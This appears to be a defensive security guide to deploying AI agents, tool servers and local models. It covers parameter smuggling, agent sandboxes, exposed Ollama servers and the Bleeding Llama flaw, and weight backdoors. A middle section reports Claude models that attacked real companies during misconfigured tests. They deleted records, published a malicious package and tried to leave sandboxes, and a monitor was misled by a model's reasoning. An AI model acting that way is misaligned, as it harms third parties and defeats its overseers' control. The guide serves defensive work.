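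The outsider with the ticket form has a harder time. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz did not observe any of the ten models tested putting a repeated or disguised field into the structure of a call, though they could have missed repeats because some vendors' interfaces hide them. The models did copy such fields faithfully when an argument was a block of JSON text, such as a settings file. A function that accepts settings in that form is therefore riskier than one that accepts a customer number.

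A dishonest supplier has an easier method, which is to add a field that the guard doesn't check. The attacking server in the last row of the table copied a well-known file-reading tool and added one required field. The agent read a note explaining what belonged there, and the model filled it in. The guard recognized only the original tool's fields, so it approved the call and left the extra field out of the log.

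Checking calls more strictly against the tool's definition stopped none of the four main attack scenarios, because the hostile calls were valid. The defence that worked parses each call once, keeps only the fields in the approved definition, and passes the result to the executor with a cryptographic seal. In tests on one pair of programs without this defence, 361 of 7,412 crafted inputs ran the attacker's action. With the defence, none did, and none of 1,120 legitimate calls were blocked.

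The executor has to verify the seal, so the manufacturer could add this check to its own order server but not easily to a supplier's parts catalogue. The manufacturer could still have the gateway write a clean copy of each approved call instead of forwarding the original text. Rejecting undeclared fields is simpler and would have stopped the supplier's trick, but all 5,778 public tools that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed accepted them. The experiments used real parsers and MCP kits, but the two researchers wrote the guards' policies themselves. They also reported three deployed products that treat capital letters one way when checking and another way when acting.

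### A read-only tool that could run commands

A tool server sometimes does more than its settings allow, even when it and the gateway agree on the call. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) discloses such a flaw in the company's tool server for PostgreSQL databases. The server has a read-only mode, on by default, that inspects each query before running it. An attacker could plant a crafted statement in content that the server processed for a legitimate user, and the statement would pass the inspection and run operating-system commands on the database's host machine.

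The flaw affected versions before 1.1.7, and only where the customer ran its own database and connected the tool server through an account with superuser rights or permission to launch programs. At the manufacturer, an agent meant to read orders could have given an outsider control of the database machine. Every earlier check would have passed, because the tunnel, the host and the function were all approved.

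The outcome depended on the account's rights, and AWS recommends a dedicated database account with only the privileges the agent needs. Such an account also protects the delegated design, because superusers bypass row-level security. A tool server connected as a superuser would show the junior clerk all 60 waiting customers even if its code had no flaws. AWS's bulletin on a similar problem in its MySQL tool server, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), calls read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and places the real boundary at the database user's permissions.

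Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference tool server for PostgreSQL, which ran each query inside a read-only transaction, but a query could end the transaction and continue outside it. Anthropic had already withdrawn the server, but people were still downloading the unpatched package 21,000 times a week. The AI assistant in pgAdmin, a popular database administration program, had almost the same weakness, according to *CVE-2026-12045 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An attacker could exploit it through text stored in the database.

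A restricted account would have prevented the unauthorised changes in each case, but not every kind of harm. Datadog found that an attacker could also alter the settings of a shared database connection so that other users' queries failed after a millisecond. The patched version closes the connection after every call.

### What a person can catch

The remaining safeguard is to ask someone before the agent acts. Its value depends on what that person sees and how often they are asked.

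Many prompts show the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to sessions with hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, as when it showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script but gave no hint of the script's contents.

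Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone is little evidence of inattention. In a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the website Hyrax reports. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 937 and missed 116, and its performance did not decline as prompts accumulated.

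Anthropic published the comparison to support its decision to make the classifier the default, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own data. Even so, a safeguard that misses six out of seven dangerous commands shouldn't be the main one. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more closely than single commands, or disagree with plans more often.

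Approving steps one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. In the ticket leak, an approver has a reason to object only if they see that the orders belong to one company and the reply goes to another. The prompt designs in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) range from one that omits the call's arguments to one that links the call to earlier actions and their combined consequence. The support desk would need something close to the second design.

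The manufacturer could save its employees' attention for actions that are hard to undo and that no rule can judge. On a day with 805 actions, the division might be:

| Action | Times a day | Ask a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 600 | No | The database already limits the rows |
| Send a standard reply filled in by the ticketing server | 150 | No | The server can check that the order belongs to the recipient |
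| Send a reply that the agent worded freely | 50 | Yes | The text could contain anything in the agent's context |
| Cancel an order | 5 | Yes | The factory may have given the slot away before anyone notices |

Employees would then see 55 prompts instead of 805. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets the agent write code without asking, but when it reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he checks each review himself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also groups permissions by consequences that people without a technical background can understand, such as spending, sending and deleting. It warns that extra prompts may work less well as people tire of them.

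When a user refuses a tool call, the refusal has to cover the outcome, not just that call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to do the task when a user denies permission. An agent that is not allowed to cancel an order might reduce the order's quantity to zero, so the order server should treat both as cancellations.

The prompt can also be wrong. It shows the call as one program parsed it, so smuggling can mislead a person as well as get past a gateway. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that showing the raw text wouldn't help much, because a repeated field or a disguised letter is easy to miss. A clerk approving a cancellation needs to see the order number that the order server will actually use.

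## Running the agent's commands on customer machines

An engineer who lets the agent use a workstation has much more to consider than a clerk approving a cancellation, who has only one function and one order number to check. A gateway can compare each call to a tool server with a fixed list of functions, but the workstation accepts shell commands, and one command can read a file, compile a program, open a network connection or start another program.

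Filtering commands by name doesn't limit the agent to a fixed set of actions. If the manufacturer permitted only the command that runs the test suite, the agent could still run other code by adding it to the tests, which it edits as part of its job.

A worker's access therefore depends on its account, its files and its network. Anthropic tells customers that tools run with the worker process's permissions, and that customers should mount only the directories those tools need. If the worker runs under the engineer's own account, the agent can use the engineer's keys to the source code server and open the pump designs on a shared drive. It may also be able to bypass the gateway. For example, if the workstation can connect directly to the order database and a configuration file contains the password, the agent can exceed tunnel B's cap of 50 order lookups an hour.

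### From registration to teardown

A session on one of Cursor's shared pools runs as follows, according to Cursor:

1. An administrator enables self-hosted machines and creates a service account key. Personal keys cannot start pool workers.
2. The company starts the worker program on a machine, usually inside a checked-out repository. The program opens a long-lived outbound HTTPS connection to Cursor and joins a named pool.
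3. An engineer starts an agent from Slack, GitHub or Cursor's own app. The request waits until a free worker claims it, and that worker then serves only this agent.
4. The worker runs any session-start hooks, which are scripts that the company or the repository supplies. If an administrator has allowed it, the worker also receives a short-lived GitHub token and secrets stored in Cursor's dashboard.
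5. Cursor sends tool calls down the connection. The worker executes them and returns the results, and it uploads screenshots and videos to Cursor's storage.
6. When the session ends, the worker waits for follow-up messages, for an hour by default, and then exits. The customer's own software has to reset or destroy the machine.

The hooks can be stored in the repository, and anyone who can edit them there can probably run a command on the worker without manipulating the model.

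In Anthropic's version, the worker claims sessions from a queue called an "environment", which has its own key. The worker also downloads skills, which can include programs that the agent runs directly. The customer has to supply the code the agent works on, because Anthropic rejects requests to attach files or GitHub repositories to a self-hosted session.

The customer also chooses how much to separate sessions from each other. In the simpler of the two setups that Anthropic documented in June, the worker runs every command directly on its host. In the other, a small program on the host watches the queue and launches a new container for each session. When the session ends, the container exits and Docker deletes it, leaving only a folder of finished work on the host.

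| | Stays on the customer's machine | Goes to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The full checkout, build caches, credentials stored on the machine | Parts of files that the model reads, command output, screenshots and videos |
| Anthropic | Working files, finished output, the worker's logs | Inputs and outputs of tool calls, changes to the agent's stored memory |

A credential stays on the customer's machine only as long as no command prints it. If the agent lists the machine's environment variables to find out why a build failed, the output sent to the vendor will include any passwords they contain.

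Cleanup can also fail. Anthropic's worker keeps a copy of the agent's memory during a session and deletes it at the end, but Anthropic warns that the copy remains if the worker stops without running its teardown. On a shared machine, the next session might be able to read it.

### Laptops, servers, containers and virtual machines

| Machine | Stored credentials | Leftovers between jobs | Escape from isolation | Neighbouring machines and cloud metadata |
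|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | The owner's keys, saved tokens and browser sessions | Everything, until the owner cleans up | Nothing to escape from, unless the owner adds a barrier | Whatever the owner can reach, including over a VPN; normally no metadata service |
| Shared persistent server | Keys for every project it serves | Files and background programs that can affect later jobs | User accounts are the main barrier | The server's network; the server's cloud role, if it has one |
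| Disposable container | What the launch script passes in | Mounted folders and shared caches | Shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host | Often the host's network and cloud role, unless the company blocks them |
| Disposable virtual machine | What the launch script passes in | Snapshots and shared caches | Has its own kernel, so an attacker needs a flaw in the software that separates virtual machines | Whatever its firewall and cloud role allow |

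The manufacturer's workstation belongs in the first row. Cursor lets several agents share a personal machine, where they use the git credentials stored on it. Cursor doesn't send these machines any secrets stored in its dashboard, but it leaves the owner to wipe old state and refresh the checkout. The risk to the owner's files is usually a bigger concern.

Disposable machines mainly remove what a job leaves behind. A program that a hostile job leaves running in the background disappears with the machine, but the job can still copy the source code in the few minutes it has. Pertschuk says that an agent may need several minutes to rebuild its workspace on a new machine, so Cursor lets customers snapshot an idle machine and restore it later. The snapshot preserves anything malicious along with the agent's work.

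A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system's kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. All containers on a host share that kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes escape harder, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Cloudflare lets customers of Anthropic's service choose between microVMs and a lighter sandbox called an isolate for each agent. Anthropic leaves isolation inside the sandbox to the customer, so Red Hat promotes OpenShell, an open-source sandbox it helps maintain, to provide that isolation.

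Models have broken out of isolation in practice. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Most attackers wouldn't need an escape, because the worker's legitimate connections may be enough. LinuxSecurity notes that a compromised build machine can provide access to cloud credentials, package registries and production systems without any flaw in Linux. Private networks often make this easier. In October 2026, OpenAI's Codex Cloud, which runs coding agents on OpenAI's machines, became able to join customers' networks through Tailscale, a VPN service. Tailscale warned that the agent could reach nearly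 everything on such a network by default. It advises customers to tag each agent's machine and write access rules for the tag, so that the machine doesn't inherit the access of whoever created its key. A worker in the manufacturer's office needs its access limited in the same way, or a command meant to test pump software could also connect to the payroll server.

Cloud machines also have a metadata service at an internal address. It gives programs temporary credentials for the role that the company assigned to the machine. If that role can read the company's backups, any command that reaches the service can use the credentials to read them too. RunsOn's *Security*, which covers a product for running build jobs on virtual machines in the customer's own cloud account, lists IMDSv2 among the product's protections. This version of Amazon's metadata service requires callers to request a token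 first. This stops many attacks that trick a web server into fetching an address, but a command running on the machine can request the token itself.

A role with very few permissions is the better protection. RunsOn, for example, gives its build machines a role that cannot read Amazon's store of passwords and keys. Since version 3.6.1, that role also cannot change the tags that the control software uses to find and shut down machines.

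### Limits on outgoing traffic

An outsider can do little with a stolen file until it leaves the network. Anthropic advises customers to restrict outgoing traffic to the endpoints their tools need.

The list of allowed addresses can be short. A Cursor worker needs two addresses for the session, a third for software updates and a fourth for uploading screenshots and videos, plus the code host, package registry and internal services that its tasks involve. The upload address belongs to Amazon's storage service. Cursor warns that a firewall rule with a wildcard for that region would also allow traffic to every other Amazon customer's storage there. An attacker could rent storage in the region within minutes and have the agent send files to it.

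Companies often enforce the list with a proxy that checks the name of each destination. The firewall has to block every other route, because a program can ignore the worker's proxy setting and connect directly. Name lookups need a limit too, because a command can hide stolen data in them.

An attacker can still get data out through an allowed destination, as in PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork. For example, the agent needs a code host to fetch libraries, and an attacker can have an account on the same host. The manufacturer could take the code host off the allowed list by mirroring the libraries it uses on an internal server that allows downloads but not uploads. It can't remove the vendor's own address, because the worker stops without it.

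### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The agent cannot leak credentials that never enter its sandbox. At the launch of self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic described a firewall from the hosting company Vercel that adds credentials to requests at the network boundary, much as Tuskira's gateway does for tool calls. To do this for encrypted traffic, such a firewall generally has to decrypt the request first, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

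This arrangement prevents theft of the credential but not misuse during the session. If the firewall adds a registry token to every request, a hostile command can publish packages as well as download them. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to use a read-only token or block uploads at the firewall.

The worker's own key also needs protection. Anthropic's example from June passed this environment key into each container, where the agent's commands might have been able to read it. Someone with the key can collect work meant for other sessions and submit results to them. By November, Anthropic was describing a per-session secret that the worker uses instead, and it told customers to pass each secret only into that session's sandbox. A company that copied the older example may still be exposing its environment key. A revoked key stops working on the worker's next call, but Anthropic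 says it cannot tell on its own that a key has leaked.

Cursor's sample Docker script also passes a service account key into the container. The same kind of key can be used to list and claim waiting requests, so a command that read it could probably take over other engineers' sessions. Cursor accepts a short-lived access token that other software obtains outside the worker, which would be safer. RunsOn limits access further by giving each build machine a registration that works for a single job.

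### The attack on PyTorch's build runners

Software projects had many of these problems before agents existed. A build runner is a machine that tests a project's code whenever someone proposes a change. Like a worker, a self-hosted runner belongs to the customer, collects jobs from a cloud service and runs the commands in them. The commands come from files in the project, so an attacker who can change those files can choose the commands without having to fool a model.

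In 2023 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan took over runners belonging to PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. PyTorch had attached its own machines to a public repository, where anyone can propose a change. By default, GitHub required a maintainer's approval only for test jobs from people who had never contributed. After PyTorch accepted a typo correction from the researchers, their jobs ran without approval. The machines also kept their state from one job to the next, which SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* attributes to GitHub's default setup steps.

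Their next proposed change installed a second copy of GitHub's own runner program and connected it to an account they controlled. The second runner's traffic went to the same GitHub servers as the legitimate runner's, so a list of approved destinations would not have stopped it. They then had administrator rights on a PyTorch machine and waited for a trusted job. The job came with a token that could write to the repository, and they copied it.

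They used such tokens to delete the logs of their own jobs and edit the title of a PyTorch release. They started another job that gave them two longer-lived tokens with access to more than 93 repositories. They also obtained Amazon keys that could upload PyTorch releases. A criminal could have used any of these routes to send altered software to PyTorch's users.

Stawinski and Khan reported the flaw on 9 August 2023 to Meta, whose bug bounty programme covered PyTorch. Meta said on 16 October that it considered the problem mitigated. The simplest remedy the researchers proposed was to require approval for jobs from all outside collaborators. PyTorch chose other controls, which the researchers did not examine closely enough to judge. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's runners earlier that year.

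If the machines had been disposable, the intruders could not have stayed on one to wait for a trusted job, as long as the images used to create the machines were clean. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan (2023) reported that a misconfiguration at GitHub gave him access to internal systems. He judged it very likely that an attacker could have used the flaw to put malicious code into the images for all of GitHub's hosted runners.

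Companies have made firm rules based on such cases. *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, the energy company Equinor's guide for its developers, forbids self-hosted runners on public repositories and recommends machines that don't persist. On public repositories, Cursor lets only owners and collaborators send work to a company's pool through GitHub comments. The PyTorch trick would not work there, because having a typo fix accepted makes someone a contributor, not a collaborator.

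The manufacturer's ticket form has no such check, and a stranger's fault report can lead the agent to run tests on the workstation. The manufacturer could require an engineer to approve any test run that starts from a public ticket. It could also run those tests on a disposable machine and build its software releases on another, to keep hostile tests off the machine that holds the credentials for publishing pump software.

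### Four security tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes cases where Claude models had far more network access than anyone intended. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and none of the prompts listed the systems it was allowed to attack. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

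| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
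| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models wrote that they believed the internet was simulated. By September it no longer accepted that explanation and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

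Part of the evidence for this came from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to proceed when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

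Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. With the reasoning visible, the monitor had also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A company that reviews its workers' commands should therefore judge what each command does before reading the agent's explanation.

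Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet during tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

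### From security tests to office work

These incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would attack a stranger's computer. The models were instructed to break into something, and Anthropic had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany its released models. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no other case as severe when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. That total can't be used to calculate a rate, because many of the transcripts came from settings where the model had no open internet access.

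Models also push past boundaries outside security work. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and server administration that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

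The newer models did much better, but the figures don't predict behaviour at a real company. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated setting, which a model could correctly identify as fake. Nobody knows how often ordinary work produces a task that is impossible within the rules. At the manufacturer, one example could be a test that needs a licence server the worker cannot reach. An agent trying to make the test pass might look for another machine that can reach the server.

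Released products also have protections that the tests lacked, but these are incomplete. Anthropic estimated that the classifier in its coding agent's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

The configuration mistake is more directly relevant to office work than the models' behaviour, because it did not depend on a hacking exercise. The people running the tests believed the machines were offline and told the model so in the prompt. The manufacturer could make the same mistake with a single firewall rule. It can check by running commands on the worker that try to reach an outside website, the order database and, on a cloud machine, the metadata service. It can repeat these checks whenever someone changes the network.

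## Calling models that run on customer hardware

Any check of a worker's network should include the server that runs the manufacturer's local model, because it receives the full text of every contract the support desk asks about. If the workstation can connect to that server, so can a command that a hostile ticket led the agent to run. Even if nobody breaks in, the model's answers go to the vendor and can repeat what the contracts say.

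### Which model is in charge

When a clerk asks whether a customer can claim compensation for a late part, the hosted agent sends the contract number through tunnel B. The tool server then puts the contract into a prompt for the local model. The vendor's model still plans the task.

With Microsoft's bring-your-own-model feature, the customer's model chooses the agent's tool calls, while Microsoft's cloud still runs the agent loop. Microsoft's *Bring your own model to Foundry Agent Service* explains that an administrator first registers a model gateway, a server that passes requests on to one or more models. Microsoft's cloud then sends the agent's context to that gateway. The feature has been generally available since 27 April (budzynski, 2026, *Bring Your Own Model to Foundry Agent Service Is Now Generally Available*).

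An agent built on Foundry Local can run entirely on a customer's premises. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that Foundry Local was generally available on Azure Local, its system for running Azure services on a customer's own servers. The part that runs agents works without an internet connection but is still in preview.

| Arrangement | Model that plans | Where the agent loop runs | What the vendor receives |
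|---|---|---|---|
| Local model as a tool behind a tunnel | The vendor's | Vendor's servers | The request to the local model and its answer |
| Bring your own model | The customer's | Microsoft's servers | The whole conversation and the tool results |
| Agent on Foundry Local, disconnected | The customer's | Customer's servers | Nothing |

Bringing a model therefore gives the customer control over the model but doesn't keep the conversation from Microsoft. It also gives the local model more power. Hostile text can make a summariser return a bad summary, but it can make a planning model call any tool the agent has. In Microsoft's service, those tools may include file search, browser automation and MCP tool servers. The customer has to supply its own content filters and other safeguards for the model.

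Microsoft's service signs in to the gateway with an API key, OAuth client credentials or a managed identity, which is an account that Azure runs for the project. A copied API key may work from anywhere. With a managed identity, the gateway can check that a token comes from the right organisation and application and names the right recipient. These methods all identify the project rather than the clerk, so the gateway can't apply the clerk's permissions. The agent service must also be able to reach the gateway, either over the internet or from inside the virtual network it uses. To use the virtual network, the manufacturer would need to link it to its machine room.

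A disconnected Foundry Local deployment would involve no vendor transcripts or tunnel credentials. The model could still follow instructions hidden in a ticket, and the manufacturer would have to do without the vendor's models and injection detectors. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* (2026) explains that the software is installed through Azure Arc, the company's service for managing machines outside its own cloud. So in a connected deployment, prompts stay local, but Microsoft's management systems could probably still be used to send software into the cluster.

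### Who can reach the model server

Foundry Local requires a key or token for each request to a model. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, requires no login for its local interface, so anyone who can connect to it can list and use the models, download new ones, and copy or create others.

Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes a setting, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that Ollama's own documentation says the same. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data security company, instead states that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. Docker may explain the disagreement, because Ollama's example for Docker opens the port to other machines. Docker also routes that traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall,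 so an administrator who has blocked the port in ufw may wrongly believe that it is closed.

Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, and that 4,209 of them (54.8%) had traces of outsiders in their lists of models. Germany had the most servers, with 1,306. The traces included markers left to show that a server accepted commands, and models loaded from bare internet addresses. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. The paths show which files the intruders wanted, but are not evidence that they obtained them.

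Other counts are far higher because they measure different things. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys recorded 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. Cyera put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000 in May. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software of any kind in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable. These figures can't be combined into a trend for Ollama, since a total collected over 293 days will exceed a one-day count even if nothing changes.

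Strangers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed over four weeks from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate text. Roughly three quarters of the requests were attempts to find out what a server had, such as which models.

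Some intruders want free computing time. They use the model to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, an intruder could use that account through the open server and may be able to run up a bill on it.

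Even on a well-guarded server, someone at the manufacturer could switch the summariser to one of those cloud entries. The contracts would then go to Ollama's cloud, while the tool server's setup would look the same. Ollama has a setting that disables its cloud features, and a server that handles contracts should probably use it.

An API key may not protect every address on a model server. In *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, Chaudary (2026) tested version 0.33.0 of vLLM, another program for serving models, with an API key set. The usual address for chat requests rejected a request without the key, but a second address, "/invocations", accepted it. The usage statistics page was also accessible without the key. Chaudary fixed both problems with a proxy that forwards requests only to listed addresses. This was one engineer's test of one version, but it takes only a few minutes to repeat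 on any model server.

An attacker can reach a model server even if it isn't on the public internet. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one setup of NVIDIA's agent software that left an Ollama interface on a Windows machine without a login. An attacker could have reached the interface by DNS rebinding, in which someone visits a malicious web page whose domain name then switches from the attacker's server to an address on the visitor's own machine or network. The browser still treats that address as the same site, so the page's script can send it requests. In this case, the script could have planted lasting instructions in the local model.

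Model gateways are valuable targets because they often store credentials for several models and providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, in which intruders collected credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency.

At the manufacturer, only the tool server needs to contact the model. If both run on one machine, the model server can refuse all connections from other machines. If they run on separate machines, a proxy that requires a login can forward only requests for answers. The proxy would be particularly important if the manufacturer listed the model's web interface directly with OpenAI's tunnel client, since Ollama offers its management functions through the same interface.

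### A flaw that exposed other users' prompts

Cyera found a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that could expose the contracts themselves. It calls the flaw Bleeding Llama and rates it 9.1 out of 10 for severity. An attack has three steps, none of which needs a password:

1. The attacker uploads a model file that declares a block of numbers much larger than the data it contains.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from the file. Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in its memory into the new model.
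3. The attacker uses Ollama's own upload function to send the new model to a server they control.

The copied memory can include other users' prompts, the instructions given to running models, and environment variables, which often hold passwords and API keys. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that versions before 0.17.1 are affected.

An outsider on the internet couldn't reach the manufacturer's server to do this, but a hostile command on the engineer's workstation might. The command could take contracts that the agent's own functions would never return. Updating Ollama fixes the flaw. Blocking outgoing connections from the model server would stop the last step even on an old version of Ollama, and would probably also stop similar attacks not yet disclosed. The server needs those connections only to download models, which an administrator can do by hand.

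### What a hash or signature shows about the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. They usually come as a large file from a public site. Changing even one weight changes the file's digest, or hash, so the manufacturer can check whether the file was altered by comparing its digest with the one the publisher lists.

An intruder who controls the download page can also change the listed digest. A digital signature helps the manufacturer detect this. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and the manufacturer checks the signature with a public key that it obtained separately. The intruder can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

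Both checks cover only what happened after the publisher computed the digest or signed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several people who could have tampered with a model earlier, including its developer, someone who poisoned its training data, and anyone who later fine-tuned, merged or compressed it. Compression is very common, and 72% of the compressed formats observed in the SentinelLABS data used four bits per weight. A compressed file has a different digest from the developer's original, so a customer who downloads one also trusts whoever compressed it.

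Tampering could leave a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Matsuoka describes it as a switch. The model behaves normally and passes its tests unless the trigger turns the switch on, which makes it follow the attacker's rule. The trigger could be a rare phrase, a date, the name of a tool, or a combination of ordinary terms that might appear in a contract. There are too many possible triggers to test them all. Testing the model in a chat window also can't establish how it will behave inside an agent, because some triggers exist only there.

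The damage a backdoored model can do depends on the system around it. Matsuoka notes that a model cut off from the network has no way to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. A backdoored summariser at the manufacturer could send data out only through its answers, but in Microsoft's bring-your-own-model arrangement the same weights would choose the agent's tool calls. Researchers have built working backdoors in experiments, but Matsuoka found no public case, in evidence up to 5 August 2026, of the full chain he studied, from a dormant implant to destruction across many systems at once.

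A model can also change after the manufacturer has checked it. Someone who reaches an unprotected Ollama server could probably replace a model with another of the same name. Planted instructions like those in the NemoClaw case are harder to spot, because Ollama stores a model's instructions separately from its weights, so the weight file's digest would still match. The manufacturer would have to check the digest of the whole package, including the instructions, each time the server loads the model.

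### Copies in logs and caches

A contract can remain in several places after the model has summarised it.

| Place | What it may keep | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | A temporary copy of the contract | Delete it after each call |
| Proxy or model gateway | The full prompt and answer, if logging includes them | Log the time, caller and size only |
| Model server's memory | Recent prompts and the model's working data | Restart the server on a schedule and separate groups of users |
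| Vendor's session transcript | The answer and the agent's request | Return less, and delete old sessions |

The model's working data includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new word. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) treats this cache as sensitive because reading it may let someone reconstruct the prompt, and altering it may let them steer the model without changing any visible text.

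Some servers also share cached work between requests that begin with the same text. A user could guess how another user's prompt begins, send that text, and measure the response time. A fast response suggests that the guess was right. This matters little if the summariser is the model's only caller. If engineers and the sales team use the same server, the manufacturer should turn off cache sharing between the two groups.

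Test results can contain contract text too. Foundry Local can evaluate a model by running it on a set of examples and storing the scored results on the customer's cluster. If the manufacturer used real contracts as examples, those results would need the same protection as the contracts themselves.

### The contract summary

Text sent in either direction between the hosted agent and the local model may be unsafe, because a malicious ticket may have influenced the agent's requests and a malicious contract may have influenced the model's replies. The manufacturer also wants to release only as much of the contract as the clerk's question requires.

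Suppose the contract promises delivery within 45 days, sets a penalty for lateness and gives the customer a secret 18% discount. The clerk needs only the first two facts. A free-text summary might mention the discount because it seems important, and the discount would then be in the vendor's transcript.

The customer's lawyers also wrote part of the contract. They could have hidden an instruction in it that any summary should advise the reader to cancel the customer's overdue invoices. The local model might pass that advice on to the hosted agent. Many local models are small, which may make them easy to fool. Without a defence, about one in six attacks succeeded against the mostly small models that Xu and colleagues tested.

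A fixed answer format limits both problems. The tool server could require three fields: a delivery deadline from 0 to 365 days, a yes or no for the penalty, and a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days. It would reject anything else. There are 366 × 2 × 3 = 2,196 possible answers, so each one can carry at most log₂ 2,196, or about 11 bits of information. A free-text summary of 300 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in theory carry 300 × log₂ 100,000, or nearly 5,000 bits. That is enough to hide a short price list in a summary that looks ordinary.

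| Request and answer | What can leak | Can instructions reach the hosted agent? | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|---|
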